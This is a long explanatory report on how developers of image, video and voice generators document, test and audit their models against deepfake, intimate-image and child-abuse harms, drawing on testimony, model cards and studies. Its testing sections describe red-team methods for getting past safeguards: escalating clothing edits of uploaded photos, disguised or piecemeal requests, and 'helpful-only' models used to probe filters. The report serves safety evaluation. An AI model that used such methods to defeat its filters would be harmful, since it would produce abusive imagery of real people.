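# Pre-release testing, third-party audits and human rights impact assessments for foundation models that generate synthetic media

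## What was proposed alongside watermarking and detection of synthetic media?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. Some generate images, video or audio. Their output is synthetic media, as is a real recording altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. The developer, which European Union law calls a "provider", trains and releases the model. A deployer uses the model or puts it into a product, such as a photo-editing app.

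Most early responses to deepfakes mark the finished file as synthetic, attach a record of its origin, or analyse it for traces of AI. In his September 2023 written testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Sam Gregory asked legislators to add duties that start earlier, with the people who build the models. He wanted documentation, pre-release testing, outside audits and human rights impact assessments. Gregory was then executive director of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights.

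### What synthetic media does to people

Most synthetic media harms nobody, and Gregory thought the vast majority of it was made without malice. He defended AI satire as protected speech. The clearest harms come from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which shows a person naked or in a sexual situation without their agreement, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Both can be real or synthetic. Women are the main targets of NCII, and Gregory pointed out that such a fake need not be high-quality or hard to make to do harm.

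Cloned voices are used for fraud. In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official transcript of a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell describes a case from her state. A family in Pierce County, Washington, answered the phone and heard what sounded like their daughter. The scammers' story was that, after a car crash, a man would hurt her unless the family wired $10,000.

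Political deception is common too. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* lists fake "leaked conversations" from elections in Bolivia and Iraq, and a wave of deceptive media during the 2025 war between Iran and Israel. It is less clear how much this changes people's minds. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal blog's summary of a large expert assessment, reports measurable shifts in belief in experiments but little evidence so far of manipulation at scale. It also describes growing criminal use of AI output for scams, extortion, NCII and CSAM. The evidence of harm to individuals is therefore much stronger than that of harm to electorates.

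Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on a real recording can call it fake. Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend", and Gregory said it was the most frequent problem in WITNESS's work on suspected deepfakes. That work concentrates on high-profile, disputed clips, so the finding probably overstates how common the tactic is. But disputed clips are the ones that matter to someone who has filmed a war crime.

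Gregory sorted the harms by their source. Accidental harms happen when a tool does not work as promised, such as when a chatbot invents facts. Misuse harms happen when a person exploits a tool that works properly, as with the cloned voice. Supply-chain harms arise during development, from biased training data or from personal photos and artworks that developers took without consent. A label on the finished image does not help the artist whose work went into the training data. He called the gradual loss of trust in all recordings a structural harm.

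### Marks, records and detectors

A watermark is information embedded in the media. It can be a visible label, which anyone can crop out, or an invisible pattern, which an encoder adds by changing the file very slightly and software can later detect. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente (2023), in *Regulating Transparency in Audiovisual Generative AI*, an article that expanded on the testimony, noted that invisible watermarks increasingly survive filters, colour changes and compression. But one company's detector may not read another company's watermark. Users of an open-source generator can also simply delete the line of code that writes the watermark. Such generators are widely used, and the article cites a count of more than 11 billion images from models in three open-source repositories. Researchers at Meta have tried to build the watermark into the model itself, which would make it harder to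 switch off.

Provenance metadata records where a file came from and how it was changed. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Microsoft and Adobe. The camera or software attaches this record to the file and signs it cryptographically, so that later tampering invalidates the signature. A valid signature identifies who vouches for the file but doesn't establish that its content is true. Many social media platforms strip metadata when users upload a file. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend pairing the signed record with an invisible watermark that leads back to the record if the metadata is stripped. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. These attacks will matter more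 because laws that take effect in 2026 will require wide use of these methods.

Detection tools are meant for files that carry no mark, and they look for statistical traces of AI generation or editing. In Gregory's experience, the tools often needed an expert to interpret the results and failed on generation techniques they had not been built for. When members of the public used them, the results sometimes raised doubts about real footage. He still wanted more investment in the tools because journalists and election officials need some way to examine suspicious clips. Two years later, according to Tech Policy Press, the ability to detect deception still lagged behind the ability to produce it.

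How much these measures help depends on the harm. They work fairly well against political deception, since a voter who learns that a clip is synthetic can discount it. Signed footage can also rebut a false claim that a real video is a deepfake, provided the person filming had a suitable device and felt safe using it. Gregory worried about the citizen journalist who had neither, and whose real video would then look suspicious for lack of a credential. The family in Pierce County had only a frightening phone call, with no file to inspect. The measures mostly fail to address the harm of NCII, because a labelled intimate image still injures the person shown. Her classmates or colleagues may know that it is fake and share it anyway. Marks can help a platform find and remove copies, but only after the image has been made. Labelling CSAM does not make it acceptable either.

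### The WITNESS proposal

Gregory proposed combining the technical measures with mandatory duties earlier in the process. Developers would document their foundation models openly and test them before release, third parties would audit the models, and human rights impact assessments would take place both before and after release. This proposal takes up one sentence of his fifteen-page statement, most of which concerns provenance and privacy. The list appears once more, in slightly different words, among the processes on which he wanted legislators to consult affected communities. His October article with Vazquez Llorente repeats it almost unchanged. Neither text specifies who would audit, against which criteria, or what would follow if a model failed, so anyone drafting a law from the list would have to supply most of the content.

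One reason for these proposals is that ordinary people cannot protect themselves from deceptive synthetic media, so someone else has to. Gregory cited research in which people failed to spot cloned voices, generated faces and face swaps. He also discouraged the popular advice to look for distorted hands, because developers soon fix such flaws.

Gregory proposed a "pipeline of responsibility". Different people build the foundation model, sell tools based on it, make a particular clip, publish it and watch it, and each controls something the others do not. A platform, for example, cannot reliably detect AI content at scale by itself. In written answers that the Senate Commerce Committee published with the transcript, Gregory argued that detection would need cooperation and shared standards along the whole pipeline, including from model developers. A law aimed only at the end of the pipeline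 would not address the developer's choices, which determine what everyone downstream can do.

Gregory also wanted a rights-based approach, "not only a risk-based approach". Risk-based regulation reserves heavy duties for dangerous uses of AI. He objected that high-risk uses of synthetic media are hard to define in advance, because the danger depends on context and on who is affected. For example, a face-swapping tool that poses little danger in a film studio may do serious harm when used on a schoolgirl. He added that risk-based rules leave much of the responsibility to private companies, and that the resulting gaps may harm people who are already vulnerable. A rights-based approach starts from people's rights, such as privacy and free expression, and assesses whether a system respects them. WITNESS's *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes*, the recommendations behind the testimony,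 recommends that companies and legislators base their threat models on the experience of vulnerable people facing similar harms.

This approach limits regulators as well as companies. Gregory opposed any system that would reveal who made a piece of content, and he wanted provenance for non-AI media to stay voluntary, because authoritarian governments could use compulsory records to track people. The approach is hard to apply in practice because rights do not come with thresholds, and a developer with three weeks of testing time still has to judge risk when deciding which dangers to test for.

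### What the other witnesses supported and resisted

Victoria Espinel, chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Adobe and IBM, told the senators not to wait to legislate. She asked for a law requiring companies to run risk management programmes, carry out annual impact assessments and publicly certify that they had done so.

Espinel's proposal resembled Gregory's request but differed greatly in scope. She defined "high-risk" systems as those that determine a person's eligibility for things like housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. An image generator determines none of these, so under her definition an app that undresses women in photographs would not need an impact assessment. Company teams would also write the assessments themselves, partly because sharing the details with third parties could expose trade secrets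 and private data. On deepfakes, she pointed to provenance work by Adobe.

Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, was more reluctant. He wanted Congress to check first whether existing law, such as the rules on fraud and civil rights, already covered each harm, and to legislate only for the gaps. He supported telling consumers when they are dealing with AI, and mentioned that companies already publish model cards describing their models' features and limits. He resisted prescriptive transparency rules and any duty to disclose source code. In written answers about the EU's draft AI Act, he argued that a foundation model should carry obligations only when someone puts it to a high-risk use. This is his main disagreement with Gregory, because it would mean that a developer whose model can produce NCII owes little until a deployer's product qualifies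 as high-risk.

Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to Gregory's position on outside checks. He wanted developers to document training data in a standard form that an auditor could verify, as with financial statements, and to produce a validation report before deployment in high-stakes fields such as health care, recruiting and criminal justice. For image and video generators, his main request was a compulsory watermark with a matching detection tool. Asked about the limits of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, he complained that recent exercises had focused only on "prompt hacking" and left out the system's wider impact.

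Senator Ted Cruz opposed mandatory impact assessments most bluntly, comparing them to environmental reviews of public projects. He wrote that those reviews average over 600 pages and take four and a half years on average. He asked Espinel for evidence of what AI assessments would cost small, medium and large businesses. She replied that a short, focused list of questions would keep the burden down, but gave no figures. Cruz's numbers come from a quite different activity, but his worry about small companies is reasonable, and Espinel did not resolve it.

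### The four mechanisms

Documentation is the developer's written account of a model, covering its training data, intended uses, tests and known limits. A model card covers the model itself, and a system card covers a whole product built on it. Pre-release testing, which includes red-teaming, tests the model and its safeguards before people outside the developer can use it. Safeguards are measures that stop harmful output, from filtered training data to account rules. A third-party audit is an assessment against stated criteria by a body independent of the developer, ending in a conclusion others can rely on. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured inquiry into how an activity affects people's internationally recognised rights, and the assessors consult those people as part of it.

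| Mechanism | Who does it | When | Question it answers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer | During development, with updates at each release | What went into the model, and what is it for? | Deployers, and the public if the developer publishes it |
| Pre-release testing | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Before outsiders get access | Can someone make it produce forbidden output? | Mainly the developer; others may get a summary |
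| Third-party audit | An independent body | Before release, or at intervals afterwards | Does the developer meet the stated criteria? | The developer and whoever required the audit; sometimes the public |
| HRIA | The developer or an outside assessor, with affected people | Before release and again afterwards | Whose rights does it affect, and how badly? | The developer, and the public if it publishes |

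### From training data to a harmed person

A company building an image generator might start by collecting a huge number of captioned pictures from the web. Some would be pornographic, and many would show people who never agreed to this use. Documentation at this stage records the sources and the filters, and an auditor could check that the company actually ran the filters.

The company trains the model and adds safeguards that block sexual requests about real people. Pre-release testers then try to get around those safeguards, perhaps by uploading a photograph of a clothed adult who has consented to the test and asking for swimwear, then something more transparent. A human rights impact assessment at this stage would include asking women's organisations and child protection groups whether the product should accept photographs of strangers at all. If the answer is no, the company can drop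 the feature while that is still cheap.

At release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep its filters on and tighten them later. If it publishes the weights (the model's parameters), anyone can download the model and remove the filters. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, Gregory acknowledged that open models let outside researchers look for bias and weaknesses, but also let people fine-tune them, or train them further, to produce NCII and CSAM.

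A deployer builds a photo app on the model. Its staff can read the model card to learn which uses the developer tested. A teenager uploads a picture of a classmate and asks the app to undress her, much as users of xAI's chatbot Grok did with its image editor. If the safeguards fail, the teenager can share the image in a group chat within a minute, even if it still carries a watermark.

Testing and documentation have come too late for her. She needs the platform to delete the image and her school or the police to deal with the boy. Her case could still inform an audit or a second HRIA that gets the app changed before the same thing happens to someone else, but only if her complaint reaches the people who built the app or the model.

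## What does a foundation model's documentation tell an outsider?

People who build a photo app on another company's model depend largely on what that company publishes about it. So do journalists, regulators and anyone whose pictures may have gone into the training data. Developers and dataset creators describe their work in datasheets, model cards and system cards. These cover different things, and often nobody has written the one that would show where a model's training images came from.

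### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe datasets, in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Their questions fall into seven groups that follow a dataset from the reason for making it to its upkeep. They advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that problems would come up early. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints many of the questions, including whether the people in the data knew about the collection, whether they consented, and whether they could later withdraw consent. For someone whose holiday photos ended up in a web-scraped training set, the answer to all three would usually be no.

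Mitchell and colleagues set out the form of the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Their two worked examples, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), were a smile detector and a toxic text detector. Each answer from such a model is right or wrong, so a card can report error rates for different groups of people. A request to an image generator has no single right answer. The original form also has no field for what a model does when someone asks it to undress a classmate in a photo, so developers of image generators must decide whether to add one.

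System cards have no agreed template. Leading AI companies typically publish one as a safety report alongside each major model, according to Fortune (2025). The cards cover the filters around the model as well as the model itself, which matters for image generators because much of the blocking happens in those filters. OpenAI, for example, checks the request before generation, then any uploaded image, and then the finished picture.

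| Document | Field | Decision it should inform |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Motivation: why someone made the dataset | Whether it suits a different purpose |
| | Composition: what the items are | Whether to train on it, and what to filter out first |
| | Collection: how the creators got the data, and whether people agreed | Whether using it is lawful and fair |
| | Cleaning and labelling | How much filtering remains to be done |
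| | Uses, past and inadvisable | Which products not to build with it |
| | Distribution: who may have it, and on what terms | Whether a developer may use or share it |
| | Maintenance: who looks after it | Whom to ask to remove an image |
| Model card | Model details: version, type, licence, contact | Where to report a problem, and about which version |
| | Intended use, including out-of-scope uses | Whether a planned product is one the developer had in mind |
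| | Factors: groups and conditions that affect performance | Which people and situations to test |
| | Metrics and thresholds | Whether the developer measured what matters for the product |
| | Evaluation data and training data | Whether the test results are likely to hold elsewhere |
| | Quantitative analyses: results by group | Whether the model works badly for some people |
| | Ethical considerations and caveats | Which extra safeguards to add |
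| System card | Usually risks, safeguards and test results for the product | Whether the safeguards are enough, and which gaps the deployer has to cover |

Dataset creators fill in these fields unevenly. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) measured how much of the recommended information accompanies public datasets. The sections on uses and motivation were the most complete, while those on collection and processing were the least complete and often blank. So a company choosing training data can find out what a dataset is good for more easily than where it came from, even though questions about consent, privacy and illegal images mostly concern its origin.

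### What developers disclosed in 2026

Three recent documents allow a comparison: OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a video generator. OpenAI's image model had reached version 2.6 by November, according to the vendor Artlist (2026). xAI launched a new image generator and editor on 7 August with a post, *Image 2.0* (2026), but appears not to have published a card for it.

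| Developer | Training data sources | Sexual or child images in the training data | Likenesses of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public internet, third-party partners, users, trainers and researchers; no dataset named | Classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" harmful material, including sexual content involving minors | Sexual and other sensitive deepfakes violate its usage policies |
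| Microsoft | Captioned images of objects, scenes, people and so on, with a link to a separate data summary | Unspecified data filtering; no mention of children | Impersonating real individuals is an out-of-scope use |
| Google DeepMind | Types of media, without sources | General filtering for safety and quality | Editing of people's speech restricted for now |
| xAI | No card | No card | No card |

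OpenAI reports the share of adversarial requests that produced a forbidden image in each of nine policy areas, and warns that its automated labels may contain errors. However, it puts compromising depictions of real people in a leftover category, along with religious satire and attempts to trick the filters, so a reader can't work out how often testers managed to fake an image of a real person. OpenAI also mentions separate evaluations for higher-risk content involving minors, but publishes no figures from them.

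Microsoft sums up its safety results in one sentence, saying they were "broadly consistent with the prior model version". That doesn't help readers who don't know how the prior version did. In the last line of the card, Microsoft promises updates "as training completes", although it gives 22 July as the end of training and released the model in August. The line looks like a leftover from a template, which weakens confidence in the rest of the card. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI describes a known failure specifically enough for a deployer to act on it, such as a type of clothing edit that the filters tend to miss.

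Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the web version of that model's card, covers training data and filtering in three general sentences. For training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card*, which covers an image model, refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which in turn refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Describing shared training data only once is reasonable. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* also refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for acceptable uses and further safety details. Gemini 3 Flash produces only text, so its card is a poor place to learn what an image model will do with a photograph of a real person.

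xAI does document its text models. It has traded as SpaceXAI since becoming part of SpaceX, and in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which is about forty pages long, it reports that the model complied with none of the requests in its child-safety test. Grok 4.6 can't produce images either, so this result has no bearing on Grok's image editor. The company also filed the summary of training content that EU law requires, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it had updated for Grok 4.6. It reports using more than a billion images, some of them from posts on X, and describes its removal of illegal material in two sentences. xAI published a similar summary for its voice model in July, but apparently none for the image generator.

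When a developer doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders have to guess what it contains. In Consumer Federation of America's *Spicy Grok Request for Investigation* (2025), a coalition of consumer groups asked for an investigation of Grok's "spicy" mode, which produces sexualised images and video. The coalition pointed out that xAI does not disclose its training dataset. It cited a study that had found 102 million images of real people in a different dataset, and argued that xAI's probably contained many too. The inference is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

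Developers who publish their models' weights don't necessarily publish more about their data. Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight model Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens (small units of data) of text, images, audio and video. In *Inkling*, a post on his software blog, Willison found the model card much shorter than he expected from American labs, and the accompanying data documentation shorter still, with "almost nothing of interest in it". Inkling is a general multimodal model, so it is only loosely comparable to dedicated image generators.

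### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023 a group of academics has scored developers on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested for them. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and whether the developer reports misuse.

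The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them. Seven wrote their own transparency reports. For the other six, the team gathered public information, partly with AI agents whose findings it checked by hand. Companies could then respond and disclose more. Those that wrote their own reports and engaged more scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise.

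The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle and averaged 36. Open weights alone were a poor predictor of a company's score, since IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

In 2024 the average was 58, up from 37 in 2023. Part of the sharp fall since then is probably because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025, made several of them harder, and added companies that scored badly. Among companies in both editions, Amazon lost only 2 points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies have also become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

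Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Companies have an obvious motive to keep their data sources secret, since naming a source may help a copyright holder sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies disclose least about.

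The Index is at best a rough guide for synthetic media. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists only one image generator, Midjourney V7, among the models assessed. The team assessed OpenAI on its reasoning model o3 and xAI on Grok 3. No indicator specifically covers intimate images or the likenesses of real people. The Index also measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer can earn points by clearly describing weak safeguards.

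### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

The best-known outside check of an image generator's training data was possible only because the data was public. LAION, a nonprofit, had published LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion captioned images on the web, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, LAION wrote on its Discord server that it had tried to remove illegal material but couldn't promise it had caught everything.

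David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began looking into it around September 2023, he told an interviewer in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. US law bars most institutions, including his, from viewing CSAM to verify it, so he used perceptual hashing. Software reduces each image to a short fingerprint, which stays almost the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. A tool called PhotoDNA then compares the fingerprint with those of abuse images that investigators have already identified. This finds only known images, so Thiel also searched for pictures that resembled the matches, and outside organisations verified the new candidates.

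Thiel (2023) published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentions hundreds of known images, and press coverage of the full report put the total at more than 1,000. Both numbers are best read as minimums, since hashing misses abuse images that no one has catalogued.

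The thousand images were a tiny fraction of the 5.8 billion, but the Stanford team thought they probably made image generators more able to produce harmful output, as Fortune (2023) reported, and that they compounded the abuse of victims who appeared several times. The study did not measure how much the images changed any particular model's output. A model might also produce CSAM without having been trained on any, by combining what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children.

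LAION took its datasets down immediately. *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024) reports that its homepage still carried a notice of a safety review in early January. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that it had matched against lists from child protection organisations. This did not affect copies of the original data that people had already downloaded, or models already trained on it. Thiel's report described one of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the most popular for making explicit images, because users disliked the more heavily filtered versions that followed.

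Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, replied that it had filtered the LAION data before training. To check whether this was true and whether the filter worked, an outsider would need not only LAION-5B but also the list of images that survived the filter.

Outsiders can't check a secret dataset for CSAM. PhotoDNA needs the image files, or links to them, and OpenAI, Google and xAI publish neither for their image and video generators. Researchers can prompt a finished model for pictures, but its output can't reliably show which photographs it was trained on, and testing for CSAM this way raises its own legal problems. The only real substitute is to let an outsider run the PhotoDNA comparison inside the company. The Transparency Index includes an indicator for whether any third party has direct access to the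 training data.

Developers have an incentive to keep their training data private. LAION let everyone inspect its dataset and got headlines about child abuse images, while a company with the same images in a private dataset would have avoided that publicity. Openness is better for victims, because it let child protection organisations get the links removed from LAION's dataset, which they cannot do with a dataset they have never seen.

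### How much is a published claim worth?

The main argument for documentation is that it lets outsiders check a developer's claims. If a developer names its datasets, as with LAION-5B, others can examine them. If it reports that its filters block a certain kind of request, testers can try requests of that kind. But this works only for specific claims. OpenAI's statement that "We use advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" would be true whether the filters removed almost all of it or very little.

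Developers also decide which tests to run, which categories to merge and which results to leave out of their documentation. Standard forms help a little, because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph, but developers are free to ignore the forms.

Documentation may also come too late to inform anyone's decision. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) links to a Grok 4 card dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. Microsoft's card for MAI-Image-2.6 is dated three weeks after the model's first release, although the date coincides with the release in the EU. A deployer who built an app on either model in the meantime had no card to consult. Later corrections to a card are a good sign if they are public. xAI corrected four sets of results in the Grok 4.6 card five days after publishing it and listed the corrections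 in a changelog.

A model card doesn't bind anyone by itself. Microsoft lists impersonation as an out-of-scope use, but a deployer's customers can still use the model to impersonate people. A developer can also describe a serious weakness accurately and release the model anyway.

Legal liability probably deters companies from lying outright in a model's documentation. Consumer protection law prohibits companies from deceiving customers, and securities law penalises false statements to investors. A company that claimed to filter sexual images of children out of its training data, and never did, would be taking a serious legal risk. Liability does much less to deter vague language, because a phrase like "help prevent or reduce" is hard to prove false. Even a specific lie may stay hidden if the evidence is on the company's own servers, and a company that publishes no model card has made no statement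 that anyone could challenge.

Companies take a greater legal risk by leaving information out where the law penalises omissions as well as false statements. PC Gamer reported that SpaceX, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, told investors that Grok's "spicy" mode was a risk to its business. xAI has apparently never described that danger in a model card for the people whose photographs its users upload.

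## How is an image, video or voice generator tested before release?

Every safety figure in a system card comes from a test that the developer designed. The developer decides what output to forbid, works out who might want it and whom it would hurt, and collects prompts. People and programs then attack the model, and someone scores the results. Engineers add safeguards and test again before managers decide whether to release the model. A different choice at any of these steps can change the published figure, sometimes by a lot.

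### The policy and the likely victims

Testers can't count failures until the developer has defined what counts as a failure. This is easy for a sexual image of a child, but much harder for a stranger's holiday photo edited to show a smaller swimsuit or an unflattering picture of a president. Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that its Gemini models should not produce: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and bad medical advice. The list has no separate category for faked pictures of real people, although Google bans misrepresentation in another policy, on prohibited uses. Testers who used only the list could give a good score to a model that makes convincing fake photographs of politicians.

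Google released the image generator Nano Banana Pro in November 2025. Two weeks later, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that it had illustrated all 30 of the false claims they tried, about politicians, public health and well-known brands. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with political prompts, about 90% of attempts led to an image that it scored as safe. The two results aren't directly comparable, because NewsGuard counted as a failure any image that promoted a false claim, while OpenAI counted only images that its own policy forbids. A fake photograph that failed NewsGuard's test could therefore pass OpenAI's.

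The developer also has to consider who will misuse the model. A teenager with a classmate's photo, a fraudster with a recording of someone's daughter and a campaign worker with a week until polling day will try different things, with different levels of skill and patience. Victims and the people who support them often know better than engineers what such people will try and how persistent they are. A women's shelter could point out that an abusive former partner has hundreds of photos to try and may keep trying for weeks.

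The communities most likely to be affected by a model rarely help to design its tests, according to *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute of how developers evaluate foundation models. Researchers interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. Independent evaluators said that their clients had never asked about involving affected communities.

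### Prompts and uploaded photographs

A good prompt set contains both requests the model should refuse and requests it should fulfil, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a guide from the US government's standards agency, NIST, describes a minimal way to collect the prompts that should be refused. The developer searches the internet and its own records for prompts people have used to try to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and checks how the new system responds.

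That approach only covers known attacks, so developers also use red-teaming to find new ones. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that outside testers from the company's Red Team Network tried to make Sora 2, which generates video with sound, produce forbidden output in areas such as nudity, political persuasion and the use of people's likenesses. They also tried uploading forbidden material and looked for ways around the filters. OpenAI then turned thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming into an automated test it could rerun.

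People are better than programs at inventing attacks but worse at repeating them. One evaluator told the Ada Lovelace Institute that automated tests trade depth for breadth. They can cover many models cheaply, but each result is less informative. Google DeepMind uses both human and automated testing for its video generator Gemini Omni Flash, and the human testers come from outside the team that built the model. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* reports that, for that earlier image generator, recruits from elsewhere in the company joined the specialist testers. These recruits may think of things that specialists don't, but they still work for the developer.

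Tests that use only text prompts miss much of the danger to private individuals. A model can draw a recognisable person from a name only if it has learned that person's face, which mostly means celebrities, but a user can upload a photograph of anyone. A generator could therefore pass every text-only test and still produce a fake nude image of a user's classmate from a photograph.

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, hired an outside company, Cinder, to test for both. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card for one of these generators, the testers used text alone, text with one photograph, and text with several photographs. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a later account of tests on all five FLUX.2 models, describes the range of attacks. Some prompts asked for a forbidden image outright, while others disguised the request or assembled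 it from parts that looked harmless. With photographs, the testers tried to alter an image of a clothed person or to combine several people into one sexual scene.

### The bare model and the finished product

Testers can attack the bare model to learn what it is capable of making, or the product with all its filters to learn what a user can get out of it. For an app that runs on the developer's servers, the product test is the better guide to harm. If the developer publishes the weights, the test of the bare model matters more, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filters out. For this reason, Cinder's main results were for bare models.

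OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on the output of a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to comply with requests instead of refusing them. OpenAI would have learned little about the filters from a model that refused most of the requests itself, because it would have produced few forbidden videos for them to catch.

A product with filters can test well even if the underlying model can produce harmful content. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card*, which covers an older video generator, reports low violation rates with filters on requests and outputs. It also reports that Veo 2 could make deepfakes, though worse ones than dedicated deepfake tools. That comparison quickly becomes outdated as generators improve.

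A product may come in several configurations. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describes a video service that rejects requests to show children unless the customer has chosen a permissive setting and Google has put the customer's project on an approved list. Photorealistic images of prominent people also depend on an approved list. Testing the default settings therefore doesn't show what an approved customer can make.

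### Scoring the output

Cinder then used human labellers to decide which of several thousand images broke the policy. To count as potential NCII, an image had to show an undressed person who was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded photograph or general knowledge. The labellers also recorded how the model avoided producing such images, for example by not following the prompt or by cropping the picture, which helped Black Forest Labs decide what to train next.

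Human labels contain errors, some of them systematic. NIST cites a study in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age. A labeller with that bias could mark a sexual image of a Black child as an image of an adult, and the test would then undercount failures involving Black children. Labellers also usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. Automated nudity classifiers work best on obvious nudity, so they may miss wet or nearly transparent clothing.

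For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. This makes the verdict more consistent, but the same grader can make the same mistake all ten times. The card is still unusually useful because it reports counts as well as percentages. OpenAI tested both the model's standard mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons about a request before generating an image.

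The counts are enough to calculate two of the three main measures. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that get forbidden output to the user. Filter recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the filters catch. The false refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the system blocks.

| Measure | What it divides | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
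| Forbidden images before filtering | Forbidden images ÷ all images from adversarial prompts | 685 ÷ 3,112 = 22.0% | 464 ÷ 6,944 = 6.7% |
| Filter recall | Forbidden images caught ÷ all forbidden images | 658 ÷ 685 = 96.1% | 406 ÷ 464 = 87.5% |
| Attack success rate | Forbidden images missed ÷ all images from adversarial prompts | 27 ÷ 3,112 = 0.87% | 58 ÷ 6,944 = 0.84% |
| False refusal rate | Permitted requests blocked ÷ all permitted requests | Not published | Not published |

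The attack success rate is the share of forbidden images before filtering, multiplied by the share of those that the filters miss. In standard mode that is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%. Thinking mode had nearly the same rate. Its filters missed three times as large a share of the forbidden images, which would have made it look much more dangerous if judged by recall alone, but the model produced far fewer forbidden images because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into a harmless picture.

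OpenAI also correctly reports that 99.1% of the standard-mode images were "safe output", but that figure includes 2,427 images that the grader never classified as forbidden. The 96.1% figure is a better measure of how good the filters are, and the 0.87% figure shows how often an attack works.

The image filter alone would have caught 598 of the 685 forbidden images, and the prompt filter caught another 60 that the image filter missed.

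### Reported results for sex, likeness and deception

OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives the newest results broken down by subject, as attack success rates for two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare. The 2025 card for Sora 2 is older, but it separates sexual videos that use a real person's likeness from those that don't, and it reports false refusals.

| System | Subject | Counted against | Result |
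|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Sexual content | All adversarial prompts on the subject | 0.52% (Sunburst) and 1.04% (Flare) succeeded |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Political content | All adversarial prompts on the subject | 0.35% and 0.71% succeeded |
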